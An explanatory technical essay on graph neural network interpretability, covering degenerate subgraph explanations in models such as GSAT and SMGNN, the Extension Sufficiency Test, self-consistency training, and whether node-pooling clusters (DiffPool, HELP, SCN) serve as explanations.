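An accurate model can give an explanation unrelated to how it decides, and the training losses of several popular models don't penalize this. The theorem on trivial explanations assumed that the classifier would give every fragment of a graph its true label, but training doesn't enforce this. An extractor that reads the whole graph can work out the label itself and mark an irrelevant node to signal that label to the classifier. The classifier then only has to learn which signal goes with which label. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, a 2026 paper by Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, calls the result a degenerate explanation, meaning one that encodes the label but is unrelated to the evidence from which the model inferred it.

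### The colour example

In the paper's main example, each graph consists of red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green and one violet node that have no edges. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones and negative otherwise. The green and violet nodes are the same in every graph, so they carry no information about the label.

Suppose the extractor marks the green node when there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node when there are more blue. The classifier outputs "negative" if it receives the green node, "positive" if it receives the violet one, and a probability of 0.5 for anything else. This model labels every graph correctly, and its explanations are as short as possible. But a user would conclude that green nodes are related to the negative class, and would never learn that the model compares the number of red and blue nodes.

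We can tell that the explanation is wrong without looking inside the model. The green and violet nodes are the same in every graph, so a model that relied only on them would do no better than guessing. The high accuracy must come from something the explanation leaves out.

The choice of colours is also arbitrary. A second model could use violet for negative graphs and green for positive ones and be just as accurate. Two perfectly accurate models can therefore give the same explanation for opposite labels.

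### Why the loss allows it

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that a model like this can reach the lowest possible loss under the training objectives of GSAT, SMGNN, GMT-lin and two other subgraph models, LRI and CAL. This loss is the average over all graphs the task could produce, not just the training set, so collecting more data would not rule out such a model.

In this work, GSAT scored nodes instead of edges and used r = 0.3 on the colour task. A node with a score of 0.3 adds no penalty, and a node with a score of 1 adds −log 0.3, or 1.20. The model above marks one node per graph and always predicts correctly, so its penalty is 1.20 before weighting and its classification loss is zero. If the extractor has to mark at least one node with a score of 1, no model can have a lower total loss. SMGNN's penalty is proportional to the share of nodes it marks, so marking one node again gives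 the minimum.

Marking one red node in negative graphs and one blue node in positive graphs would give exactly the same loss as the green and violet code, although red and blue nodes are at least relevant to the task. Where the real evidence is larger than one node, the loss can even be lower for the irrelevant signal. With r = 0.7, marking the three atoms of a nitro group adds 1.07 to the loss. Marking one ring carbon adds only 0.36, and it can still signal the class if the model marks something else in non-mutagenic molecules.

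A second theorem covers this case. Collections of small subgraphs, one per class, replace the two special nodes, and each graph must contain at least one subgraph from its own class's collection. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true motif, marking them gives a loss at least as low as marking the motif. For CAL, the losses are equal whatever the subgraphs' size.

Both theorems assume that the graph fully determines the label and that the extractor's scores take only their extreme values, 1 for marked nodes and 0 or r for the rest. In the proof for GSAT, the classifier compares the scores of the green and violet nodes. This works because GSAT's random draws produce fractional weights. A marked node always gets a weight of 1, and an unmarked node gets less. If the draws kept or dropped nodes entirely, both nodes would be present in a share r of the draws, and in those draws the classifier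 couldn't tell which one the extractor had marked.

The extractor must also be able to compute the label and express it in the score of an unrelated node, which is a more demanding requirement. Ordinary message passing could not do this in the colour example, because no message reaches an isolated node. The GNN in these experiments avoids this obstacle by also giving every node a sum over the whole graph in each round. Many of the GNNs in earlier work on these models lack this step and may be less able to encode the label this way, though in a small molecule a few rounds of message passing already carry information far.

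The theorems show that a degenerate solution can be optimal, but they don't show that training will find it. Someone could also deliberately produce explanations unrelated to how the model decides, for example to hide its use of a protected attribute.

### Deleting nodes as well as edges

Suppose a graph with a negative label has three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet, and the model marks the green node as its explanation. Most faithfulness measures would give this explanation a good score.

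| Test | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid−) | red and blue tie at zero, so the label stays negative | sufficient |
| Remove the explanation (Fid+) | the classifier receives no green node and outputs 0.5 | necessary |
| Delete random edges outside it (robust Fid−) | the counts don't change, so the label stays negative | sufficient |
| Swap the rest for that of another negative graph | red nodes are still at least as common | sufficient |
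| Delete random nodes and edges outside it | blue nodes sometimes outnumber red ones, and the output changes | not sufficient |

Necessity measures don't help here because the classifier depends on the signal, so removing it changes the output even if the signal is irrelevant to the task.

A violet-node explanation is easier to detect. If the explanation of a positive graph is the violet node, keeping only that node leaves a tie between red and blue. The extractor then looks for a green node, which is absent, and the classifier outputs 0.5. The violet node therefore doesn't meet even the previous section's definition of a trivial explanation, which the green node does.

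The last row of the table is the idea behind the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). For a model f, a graph G and an explanation R, it is

EST(R, G) = maximum of d(f(G), f(G′)) over all graphs G′ that contain R and lie inside G

where d measures the difference between two outputs. A value near 0 means that nothing outside the explanation affects the prediction, at least when parts of the graph are missing.

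There are too many such graphs to try them all, so the procedure samples them. In each draw, it keeps the whole explanation and includes each node outside it with a probability of one half. Of the edges that remain, it keeps all of the explanation's edges and, on average, half of the others. It then runs the whole model, including the extractor, on the result. EST takes the largest change over all draws instead of the average, so the effect of a single damaging deletion isn't averaged out by many harmless ones.

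Azzolin, Teso and colleagues compare measures by their rejection rate, the percentage of explanations for which at least one altered graph changes the predicted label. They also count outputs close to undecided, such as a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 with two classes. They make 50 attempts per explanation with both EST and robust Fid−. Fid− allows only one alteration, so part of EST's advantage over it comes from the extra attempts.

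Even 50 attempts can be too few. In the small graph above, blue nodes outnumber red ones after about 19 per cent of random deletions, so EST would almost certainly reject the green node. With 60 red nodes and 30 blue, blue outnumbers red in roughly one draw in 2,000, and EST would fail to reject the green node about 97 per cent of the time. So a low rejection rate may only mean that the model's decisions had wide margins.

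EST also raises false alarms, because randomly deleting half of a molecule's atoms leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data. Without access to the data distribution, an auditor can't tell such a deletion from one that removed real evidence. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation.

EST's main weakness is that it only checks whether an explanation leaves out something important. In principle, adding irrelevant nodes therefore never makes the result worse, and an explanation that marks the whole graph always passes.

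EST has another gap. Even if it could try every possible graph, it would approve all prime implicants and reject only the trivial explanations that aren't prime implicants. A single carbon atom, as noted earlier, is a prime implicant for the label "contains no harmful group". A model that used a carbon atom as its signal for non-mutagenic molecules would therefore pass, even if it decided by checking for nitro and amino groups. The paper leaves open whether prime implicants can be degenerate, and this example suggests that they can.

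### What ordinary training produced

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues then trained the models with their usual losses and with settings chosen to favour small explanations. Besides the colour task, they used handwritten digits converted into graphs of image patches, the large set of 4,337 molecules (which they call MUTAG), and sentences labelled by sentiment. They modified the sentences so that each has exactly one comma and one full stop, both of which are isolated nodes. The figures in the table are percentages, and the last column describes the runs that the paper illustrates.

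| Data | Model | Accuracy | EST rejects | Fid− rejects | Robust Fid− rejects | Marked nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 | one red or one blue node |
| Colours | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 | green and violet nodes |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 | the digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 | background |
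| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 | mostly carbon and nitrogen atoms |
| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 | mostly carbon and hydrogen atoms |
| Sentiment | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | the whole sentence |
| Sentiment | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 | emotional words |

SMGNN on the colour task is the clearest failure. In the run shown, it marked the green and violet nodes in negative graphs and gave every node a score of zero in positive ones. The theorem excludes empty explanations, but the trained model evidently used the absence of marks to signal the positive class. All of that run's explanations for negative graphs passed Fid−, but 99 per cent of them failed EST. Fid− results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 45 points, which the averages don't show.

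GSAT didn't use the green and violet nodes. It marked roughly one red node in negative graphs and one blue node in positive ones. These are the trivial explanations for each label and, as with RedBlueNodes, they leave out the comparison between the two totals. In the illustrated run, EST rejected 58.7 per cent of these explanations, Fid− rejected 0.9 per cent and robust Fid− rejected none. EST probably missed many of the others because one colour far outnumbered the other.

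The results on the digit images depended heavily on the model. GSAT marked the digit, and its scores identified the digit's patches with an AUROC of 82.5. SMGNN marked background patches, and its AUROC was 43.2, slightly worse than random scores. However, SMGNN's scores had collapsed towards zero, so the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 within each graph before choosing which nodes to mark. The classifier may have received a faint version of the entire image. If so, the background patches were marked because they had the largest of many tiny scores, rather than because they served as a code, but the explanation would still mislead a reader.

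SMGNN's scores were stretched on the molecules too. Both models tended to mark individual atoms common in both classes instead of functional groups, and SMGNN sometimes gave the same explanation for opposite labels. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the colour task, because nobody knows exactly what the models should have used, and random deletions damage molecules badly. GSAT's classifier also receives the unmarked atoms, with weights near 0.7, so it's not surprising that changing them can alter the prediction.

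Miao and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.6 for GSAT on mutagenicity data, but this doesn't contradict these results. They measured it only on molecules with a marked nitro or amino group. AUROC also depends on how the scores rank the bonds, whereas EST depends on which atoms exceed a cut-off.

On the sentiment data, GSAT gave nearly every word a score close to 1. No measure can reject such an explanation as insufficient, so GSAT's perfect record is an example of the redundancy problem. SMGNN did much better. It marked words with strong emotional content, and few deletions changed its predictions. But these results exclude one run in which all of SMGNN's scores fell to zero, so its success was not reliable across runs.

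They also tested DIR, which the theorem does not cover because DIR keeps a fixed share of the graph. To find out whether it would encode the label in an irrelevant subgraph, they set limits much tighter than its usual ones. When DIR kept only 1 per cent of the nodes on the colour task, it still reached 98 per cent accuracy, and in one run it marked the violet node in negative graphs. When it kept 10 per cent of each sentence on the sentiment task, it reached 82.5 per cent accuracy while often marking punctuation and words such as "the".

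The strength of the size penalty also matters for SMGNN. On the digits and the molecules, the researchers had made it a hundred times as strong as in their standard training. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* traces a different failure to loose limits on explanation size, so asking for smaller explanations reduces one risk but increases the other. Some datasets may have no setting that avoids both failures.

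Degenerate explanations had already appeared in work on text classifiers, and several of the remedies proposed there have counterparts in graph models. One is to train a second classifier on the discarded part and penalize the extractor for leaving evidence there. DIR also has a second classifier, although it uses it differently, and DIR still marked the violet node. Another remedy is to share one network between the extractor and the classifier, as GSAT does, with mixed results. Neither remedy looks dependable, although the evidence against them comes from only a few models and settings.

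### When a model explains its own explanation

Another way to check a model's explanation is to feed it back to the model and get a second explanation. If the marked part contains everything that determined the prediction, the model should mark the same part again. Tai and colleagues (ICLR 2026) call a model that does this self-consistent. SMGNN and GSAT often aren't, and the scores that change are mostly outside the motif.

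In a follow-up from May 2026, Tai and colleagues identify the direct cause. An edge's score depends on embeddings that include messages from neighbouring nodes. In the second pass, the scores from the first pass weaken those messages, so the embeddings change even though the model's parameters don't.

The nine-bond molecule shows why irrelevant edges are more exposed. Suppose the first pass scores the nitrogen–oxygen bonds 0.95 and the ring bonds 0.1, and each node adds up the vectors it receives, as in the earlier four-atom example. After one round, an oxygen atom's vector is (0, 1, 1) in the first pass and (0, 0.95, 1) in the second. The vector of a carbon on the far side of the ring is (3, 0, 0) in the first pass and (1.2, 0, 0) in the second. The bonds inside the motif keep almost the same surroundings because the model scored them highly, while the ring bonds lose most of theirs.

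This can't be the whole explanation, because many irrelevant edges also keep their scores. Tai and colleagues propose that edges fall into three groups in a trained model. Some have features that reliably give them a high score, some have features that reliably give them a low score, and the rest have neither, so their scores depend on their surroundings. Important edges should mostly belong to the first group, since the classification depends on them.

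The limit set by the size penalty should then affect how many edges fall into each group. When the limit is loose, irrelevant edges can have high or unstable scores. As it tightens, the model reduces the penalty most by giving more of these edges reliably low scores. If it becomes too tight, even important edges lose their reliably high scores and accuracy falls.

To test this, the researchers compared the change in each edge's score with the average change among neighbouring edges. For SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with a weak penalty, these changes were more closely correlated for irrelevant edges than for important ones. The correlation for important edges rose with stronger penalties, and at the strongest, where accuracy had fallen to 81 per cent, it could exceed the correlation for irrelevant edges.

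The pattern fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Tai and colleagues infer the three groups from how the scores behave, so an edge's stability is both the reason for putting it in a group and what the group is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that they cannot identify the groups from the model's parameters and that their analysis isn't a causal proof.

### Training for consistency

The ICLR paper turns the test into a training objective. Tai and colleagues first train a model as usual. They then freeze the GNN that computes the embeddings and continue training the extractor and the classifier, with an extra loss equal to the difference between the first and second explanations:

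L_SC = |G_s⁽¹⁾ − G_s⁽²⁾|

The stated justification is that a faithful explanation, one that preserves the prediction, must be self-consistent. That doesn't follow in general, because a model can give two graphs the same label and still explain them differently. But the converse holds if the classifier uses only the weighted graph. When the original graph and its explanation produce the same weighted graph, the classifier must give the same output for both. Self-consistency therefore guarantees that keeping only the explanation preserves the prediction, which is the property training needs.

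The follow-up paper reports the effect of the extra training on four models, with ten runs of each. The next table gives its results on the mutagenicity data as percentages. "Labels changed" is how often the prediction changed when the model received only its explanation. The average score indicates how much of the molecule the model marked.

| Model | AUROC | Labels changed | Average score | Accuracy |
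|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 99.0 → 99.4 | 1.1 → 0.2 | 44 → 47 | 92.4 → 93.5 |
| SMGNN | 98.1 → 98.3 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 21 → 10 | 89.5 → 91.2 |
| CAL | 96.4 → 96.5 | 2.1 → 0.0 | 73 → 50 | 91.2 → 93.1 |
| Graph attention network | 91.7 → 81.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 89 → 100 | 93.0 → 93.7 |

GSAT and SMGNN improved on every measure, except that GSAT's average score rose slightly. Their AUROC had little room to rise here, but on BENZENE, another set of molecules with known explanations, it rose from 84 to 90 for SMGNN and from 91 to 93 for GSAT. In one example from the ICLR paper, five separately trained SMGNNs also gave more similar explanations after the extra training. This similarity is useful because a user normally sees only one of the possible models.

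The graph attention network shows that explanations can be perfectly consistent and sufficient but uninformative. It has no size penalty, and after consistency training it gave nearly every bond a score of 1, so its explanations were just the original molecule. Adding a size penalty lowered the average score to 10 and raised the AUROC to 98.

Degenerate explanations can satisfy the consistency objective too. If the colour model receives only the green node, red and blue tie at zero, so it marks the green node again. The violet node fails at first, but the extractor could learn to mark it whenever it appears alone. The model would then be completely consistent in both classes, but its explanations still wouldn't show that it compares red and blue. A size penalty wouldn't prevent this, since one node is the smallest possible explanation.

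### Discounting unstable edges

Consistency training requires access to the model and more training. The follow-up also proposes a cheaper correction, Self-Denoising, which runs the model a second time and lowers the score m of each edge in proportion to how much it changed:

corrected m = max(0, (1 − η × change) × first m)

η sets the strength of the correction. For example, suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.85 in the first pass and 0.45 in the second, while an edge in the motif scores 0.80 and then 0.78. With η = 1, their corrected scores are 0.51 and 0.78, so the motif edge now ranks higher. Any η above about 0.15 would reverse their order.

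Tai and colleagues tested this with four models on four datasets. With their main type of GNN, AUROC rose in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 points, though many scores were already close to 100. On BENZENE, SMGNN went from 84.4 to 88.1 and GSAT from 90.7 to 92.2. The second pass adds 4 to 6 per cent to the running time, compared with about 400 per cent for combining five separately trained models. Combining models and adding the second pass worked better than combining models alone, so the two corrections seem to remove partly different errors.

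These gains are mainly in plausibility, and the results for faithfulness were less consistent. For the graph attention network on mutagenicity data, the share of labels that changed when the model received only its explanation rose from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent. Tai and colleagues attribute such results partly to the classifier being unfamiliar with the corrected graphs and partly to the measure giving better scores to large explanations. Training the classifier on the corrected graphs for ten more passes raised accuracy by up to 8 points wherever it wasn't already 100 per cent, but the attention network's share of changed labels stayed at about 1.3 per cent.

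The correction also depends on wrong scores changing between the two passes. Some irrelevant edges get the same high score in both, so Self-Denoising leaves them untouched. If η is too large, the correction can push motif edges with slightly unstable scores below these irrelevant edges. The green node in the colour example would keep its full score whatever the value of η, because the model marks it in both passes.

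## How do models that merge similar nodes work, and can their clusters be read as explanations?

Node pooling models divide a graph into clusters, merge each cluster into a single node and predict the label from the resulting coarsened graph. Unlike an extracted subgraph, the coarsened graph covers the whole input, so it could show that a label depends on how the parts are arranged. But clusters explain a prediction only if the classifier depends on them, and on common datasets many pooling models do just as well with random clusters.

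### The assignment matrix

A pooling model needs a table of how strongly each node belongs to each cluster. For N nodes and K clusters, this assignment matrix S has N rows and K columns, and each row usually adds up to 1. If Z contains the node embeddings and A is the adjacency matrix, most methods compute the coarsened graph as

cluster features = SᵀZ

cluster links = SᵀAS

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns swapped. Abate, Marisca and Bianchi (2025), in *Torch Geometric Pool*, a software library with 20 pooling methods, describe nearly all of them in these terms. The methods differ mainly in how they choose S.

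Take two triangles joined by one edge. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form the first triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form the second, and the extra edge runs from node 3 to node 4. With each triangle as a cluster, the links are

SᵀAS = [[6, 1], [1, 6]]

Each 6 counts the three edges of a triangle twice, because A lists every edge once in each direction. Both 1s stand for the edge joining the triangles. The first formula adds up the embeddings in each cluster, so if every node has a single feature equal to 1, each triangle gets a 3.

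These entries are easy to read because every node belongs entirely to one cluster. If each node instead belongs 0.9 to its own triangle's cluster and 0.1 to the other, the matrix becomes [[5.1, 1.9], [1.9, 5.1]]. The link between the clusters has almost doubled, although the graph still has only one edge between the triangles, because edges inside the triangles now contribute to it. If every node belongs half to each cluster, all four entries are 3.5 and the matrix no longer distinguishes the two triangles.

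### Learning the clusters

DiffPool, published in 2018, was the first widely used method to learn S together with the classifier. One GNN produces the node embeddings Z. A second GNN produces a row of numbers for each node, which a softmax turns into positive cluster memberships that add up to 1. DiffPool adds two losses to the classification loss to shape the clusters. The link prediction loss is the size of A − SSᵀ, which is small when connected nodes share clusters and unconnected nodes don't. The entropy loss is small when each node belongs mainly to one cluster.

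For the two triangles, the link prediction loss is 2.83 if each triangle is a cluster and 4.69 if all six nodes are in the same cluster. If every node is split evenly between the two clusters, the loss is 3.00, only slightly higher than for the correct clustering, so only the entropy loss is clearly lower for the correct clustering than for the even split.

StructPool also learns soft clusters, but it assigns nodes to them with a conditional random field, a statistical model in which a node's cluster depends on its own features and the clusters of other nodes.

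SAGPool shrinks the graph by deleting nodes instead of merging them. It scores every node, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores and drops the rest, whose rows in S contain only zeros. It computes the scores with a message-passing layer, so a node's neighbours also affect its score, whereas the older Top-k pooling uses only the node's own embedding. The embeddings of the remaining nodes already contain information from neighbours that the model then deletes, so the remaining subgraph may not show everything the prediction depends on, even though it looks like an explanation.

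### Similar nodes and connected nodes

Nodes can be grouped because their embeddings are similar or because many edges join them. Oxygens in different nitro groups resemble each other, but each is bonded to the nitrogen in its own group. A chemist wants the whole nitro group as one cluster, which requires grouping by connection.

The two triangles show how much the criteria can differ. If all six nodes start with the same feature, nodes 3 and 4 have identical surroundings, so message passing always gives them the same embedding. The other four nodes also share one. DiffPool computes each row of S from such an embedding, so nodes that share an embedding get the same cluster assignment. It can form the clusters {3, 4} and {1, 2, 5, 6}, but no choice of weights will put the two triangles in separate clusters. For the same reason, two nitro groups in symmetrical positions on a ring always end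 up in the same DiffPool cluster.

Some methods reward dense connection directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs*, present GIP, a model that goes on to match the coarsened graph with prototypes. Its clustering loss is the normalised cut:

cut loss = average over clusters of (edges leaving the cluster / sum of its nodes' degrees)

A node's degree is its number of edges. One edge leaves each triangle, and the degrees in each triangle add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the loss is 1/7, or 0.14. The paper's text describes the denominator as the number of edges within the cluster, which would give 1/3, but its matrix formula gives 1/7. The clusters {3, 4} and {1, 2, 5, 6} have a loss of 0.58.

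If all six nodes are in one cluster, no edges leave it and the loss is zero, which beats the triangles. GIP therefore adds a balance loss:

balance loss = (√K / N) × (length of the vector of cluster sizes) − 1

The balance loss is zero when the two clusters have three nodes each and 0.41 when one cluster has all six.

Wang and colleagues intend this to make clusters both balanced and distinct, but it guarantees only balance. If every node belongs half to each cluster, the sizes are again (3, 3). The soft version of the cut loss is also zero, because it penalizes only edges between nodes with different memberships. This assignment minimizes both losses without separating any nodes, so only the classification loss can move training away from it.

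### HELP: clusters as recurring concepts

To be useful as an explanation, a cluster should mean the same thing in every graph. *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (Jürß, Magister and colleagues, 2023) introduces Hierarchical Explainable Latent Pooling (HELP) for this purpose. HELP runs a few rounds of message passing, then uses k-means to sort the node embeddings from a whole batch of graphs into a chosen number of groups around central points. Within each graph, it merges nodes only if they are in the same group and connected by a path within that group. Each merged node's embedding is the average of its original nodes' embeddings, and the procedure repeats on the coarsened graph.

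Each k-means cluster is a concept, and each merged piece is one occurrence of it. If a molecule has two nitro groups and k-means puts all their atoms in one cluster, HELP produces two separate nodes with the same concept, because no bond joins the nitro groups directly. The number of nodes after pooling therefore depends on the graph, whereas DiffPool always produces the same number.

Connectedness also gives HELP information that ordinary message passing lacks. An ordinary GNN cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a single hexagon if all nodes have the same features, since every node has two neighbours. HELP merges the triangles into two nodes and the hexagon into one. On a synthetic task of telling one ring from two, it reached 100 per cent accuracy, while DiffPool and an ordinary GNN reached 53.5 per cent, the share of the more common class.

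Jürß and colleagues evaluate the concepts in two ways. Completeness is the accuracy of a decision tree that predicts a graph's label from the list of concepts it contains. Conformity measures how uniform a concept is. It is the share of the concept's occurrences that belong to common types, where a type is common if it makes up at least 10 per cent of the occurrences. For example, a concept made up of 60 nitro groups, 33 carbon chains and 7 structures that each appear once has a conformity of 93 per cent.

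They compare HELP with DiffPool and with GCExplainer, a post-hoc method that clusters the node embeddings of an ordinary GNN. All figures are percentages averaged over three trained models. BBBP is a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain.

| Dataset | Measure | HELP | DiffPool | Ordinary GNN with GCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | accuracy | 77.0 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
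| Mutagenicity | completeness | 73.7 | 53.6 | 77.5 |
| Mutagenicity | conformity | 83.6 | 42.9 | 16.5 |
| BBBP | accuracy | 85.0 | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| BBBP | completeness | 80.8 | 77.1 | 86.0 |
| BBBP | conformity | 84.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

On the Mutagenicity dataset, one of HELP's concepts corresponds to the nitro group and another to aromatic rings, both of which chemists associate with mutagenicity. Others correspond to hydroxy groups and hydrogen atoms. On Reddit threads, some concepts are trees of replies and others are a central user whom many people answer. These patterns fit the two classes, discussions and question-and-answer threads.

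HELP is 3.5 points less accurate than the ordinary GNN on Mutagenicity and 5.2 points less accurate than DiffPool on the Reddit data. Both gaps are larger than the variation between runs, so the paper's description of HELP's accuracy as on a par with the other methods is generous.

Completeness also needs a baseline, and Jürß and colleagues provide one. A decision tree given only the atoms in a molecule reaches 62.1 per cent on Mutagenicity and 79.4 on BBBP, so HELP's concepts add about 12 points on Mutagenicity but hardly anything on BBBP. Even high completeness doesn't show that HELP uses the concepts as the tree does, because HELP predicts the label with further GNN layers and a small neural network. The tree is a second model, so Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies.

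Conformity is easiest to achieve with small pieces. For example, a concept made up of single hydrogen atoms scores 100 per cent. Conformity can also be low when the clustering is right. In the ring task, HELP puts rings of every size into one concept, which is the ideal solution, but the concept's conformity is zero because no ring size is common enough to count.

Users of HELP have to choose the number of k-means groups in advance, although Jürß and colleagues found that a slight overestimate does little harm. Training also doesn't optimise the boundaries between groups, because gradients pass through the merged embeddings but not through the choice of which nodes to merge. Jürß and colleagues tried estimating the missing gradients by adding random noise to the embeddings. This made training take about 9.5 times as long and gave similar results, but they lacked the resources to tune this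 version properly.

### Subgraph Concept Networks

HELP shows what it merged, but not which merged piece mattered. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, April 2026) tries to add this by scoring every cluster. Its model, SCN, assigns nodes to K soft clusters, as DiffPool does, but keeps the original graph instead of coarsening it. For each cluster, a separate GNN processes the graph again with the node embeddings weighted by their membership in that cluster. SCN averages the results into one embedding per cluster, turns it into a concept, and computes an importance score between 0 and 1. A simple output layer predicts the label from the K scores.

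Four extra losses encourage each node to belong mainly to one cluster, connected nodes to share a cluster, all clusters to be used, and similar nodes in different graphs to go to the same cluster. The last loss matters because the output layer depends on the same kind of subgraph being in the same position across graphs.

The experiments used four synthetic datasets and two real ones. In Grid, a graph is positive if it contains a three-by-three grid. In Grid-House, a graph is positive if it contains a grid or a house but not both. STARS has three classes that depend on the number of star shapes, and the class in House-Colour depends on whether a house is blue or green. The table gives, as percentages, SCN's accuracy and the completeness of its subgraph concepts, with and without the importance scores.

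| Dataset | Accuracy | Concepts alone | Concepts and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 99.4 | 61.6 | 97.6 |
| Grid-House | 89.5 | 57.4 | 82.3 |
| STARS | 99.1 | 76.5 | 98.1 |
| House-Colour | 99.6 | 50.4 | 98.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 80.5 | 56.6 | 76.7 |
| Reddit-Binary | 91.2 | 59.4 | 88.6 |

SCN is about as accurate as the same kind of network with mean pooling or DiffPool, except on Grid-House, where it is clearly more accurate. On Grid-House, the network reached 80.4 per cent with mean pooling and 50.0 per cent with DiffPool, while GIP reached 100 per cent.

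Magister and colleagues conclude that SCN finds a complete set of subgraph concepts, but the table supports this only if the scores count as part of the concepts. On House-Colour, a decision tree given all the subgraph concepts in a graph does no better than guessing, but with four scores added, it reaches 98.3 per cent. SCN computes the scores from the subgraphs, so the subgraphs must contain the information, but evidently in a form that the tree could not use. A reader who sees only the concepts would have the same difficulty.

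The cluster scores are hard to interpret. In one House-Colour graph, SCN separated the green house that decides the label from everything else, but gave it a score of 0.03, the lowest of the four clusters. Magister and colleagues explain that training doesn't tie high scores to high importance, which they acknowledge is a drawback. The output layer can learn that a low score in a certain position indicates one class. In a Grid-House example, the cluster with the motifs got the highest score, 0.76, but the three clusters of background nodes scored between 0.55 and 0.74.

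That cluster contained both the grid and the house, although the two weren't connected. Magister and colleagues suggest that the number of clusters was too low or the connectivity loss too weak. The main limitation they list is having to choose the number of clusters.

They also compared how strongly nodes belong to each cluster in SCN and DiffPool, averaging over clusters. On this measure, a model that puts all nodes in the same one of two clusters scores 0.5. SCN scored 0.97 on Grid and 0.99 on STARS, while DiffPool scored 0.50 on both. DiffPool still reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on STARS, where it had put all nodes in the same cluster, so a model can classify graphs accurately even when its clusters contain no information.

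A simpler design makes it easier to see how the clusters determine the label. *Interpretable Graph Networks Formulate Universal Algebra Conjectures* (Giannini, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) assigns every node to exactly one concept, counts the nodes in each concept and gives the counts to a linear classifier. In one of its examples, a graph has two nodes with three neighbours and three nodes with two neighbours, so its counts are (2, 0, 3), with one concept unused. The classifier's weights show how each concept affects the label. Readers still have to work out what a concept means by looking at examples of it, and the counts don't record how the nodes are connected.

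### Random clusters

Before the DiffPool result on STARS, *Rethinking pooling in graph neural networks* (Mesquita, Souza and Kaski, 2020) had already suggested that accurate models may not need meaningful clusters. The paper tested this by making the clusters deliberately bad.

They started with Graclus, a standard algorithm that groups closely connected nodes. They then ran it on the complement of each graph, which has an edge wherever the original has none, so that it grouped nodes that were not connected. The rest of the model still used the original graph. For DiffPool, they replaced the learned assignments with random numbers drawn before training and never updated. They also tested a model with no clusters, which averaged all node embeddings after three rounds of message passing. Each result in the table is an average over 20 runs. SMNIST contains handwritten digits converted to graphs.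 On ZINC, the model predicts a chemical property of a molecule, so the figures are errors and lower is better.

| Dataset | Graclus | Graclus on the complement | DiffPool | DiffPool, random clusters | No clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (accuracy, %) | 80.1 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 79.7 |
| IMDB-BINARY (accuracy, %) | 69.9 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 71.1 |
| SMNIST (accuracy, %) | 94.3 | 94.5 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 95.2 |
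| ZINC (error) | 0.429 | 0.431 | 0.459 | 0.457 | 0.443 |

Bad clusters hardly reduced performance. The results were similar for graph memory networks, which assign nodes to clusters by their similarity to learned reference points, and on five further datasets. Making DiffPool's link prediction loss a thousand times as strong also had almost no effect on its predictions.

Mesquita and colleagues attribute this to the message passing before the first pooling step. Each round mixes the embeddings of neighbouring nodes. After a few rounds, all the nodes in a graph have similar embeddings, so it hardly matters which ones the model averages. When they plotted the embeddings, those within a graph looked much alike.

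They tested the explanation by allowing only one round before pooling. Accuracy fell for nearly all models. On SMNIST it fell to 89.1 per cent for Graclus and 81.0 for Graclus on the complement, so sensible clusters now added 8 points. DiffPool still scored about the same with its learned clusters (66.6 per cent) as with random ones (66.4). MinCutPool, which trains its clusters with a cut loss and also used a single round before pooling, did better on SMNIST with its own clusters (89.3 per cent) than with random ones (82.0).

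Equal accuracy doesn't prove that a trained network ignores its clusters, because two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and one trained with good clusters might depend on them. Another experiment by Mesquita and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They shuffled the order of the nodes in the ZINC validation graphs while keeping DiffPool's random assignments fixed, which moved nodes into different clusters. The error stayed close to that of a version that shuffling cannot affect. Those networks, at least, barely used information about which cluster each node was in, so it would be a mistake to read their clusters as reasons.

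### What later work adds

Bianchi and Lachi (2023) wrote *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* to correct what they regard as misconceptions about pooling. They prove that pooling preserves the ability to tell two graphs apart under three conditions: the embeddings of the two graphs have different sums before pooling, each node's memberships add up to the same constant, and the cluster features are SᵀZ, where S contains the memberships and Z the node embeddings. If every row of S adds up to 1, the cluster features have the same sum as the node embeddings, so two graphs with different sums before pooling still differ afterwards.

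DiffPool and MinCutPool meet the conditions on S and the cluster features, but SAGPool and Top-k don't, because a deleted node's memberships add up to zero. Bianchi and Lachi give an example of two different graphs that Top-k reduces to the same graph, whatever scoring weights it has learned.

This is a good argument for merging nodes instead of deleting them, but it doesn't show that the clusters have to be meaningful. DiffPool's random assignments also pass through a softmax, so their rows add up to 1 and they satisfy the same conditions. If anything, the theorem helps explain why random clusters work so well.

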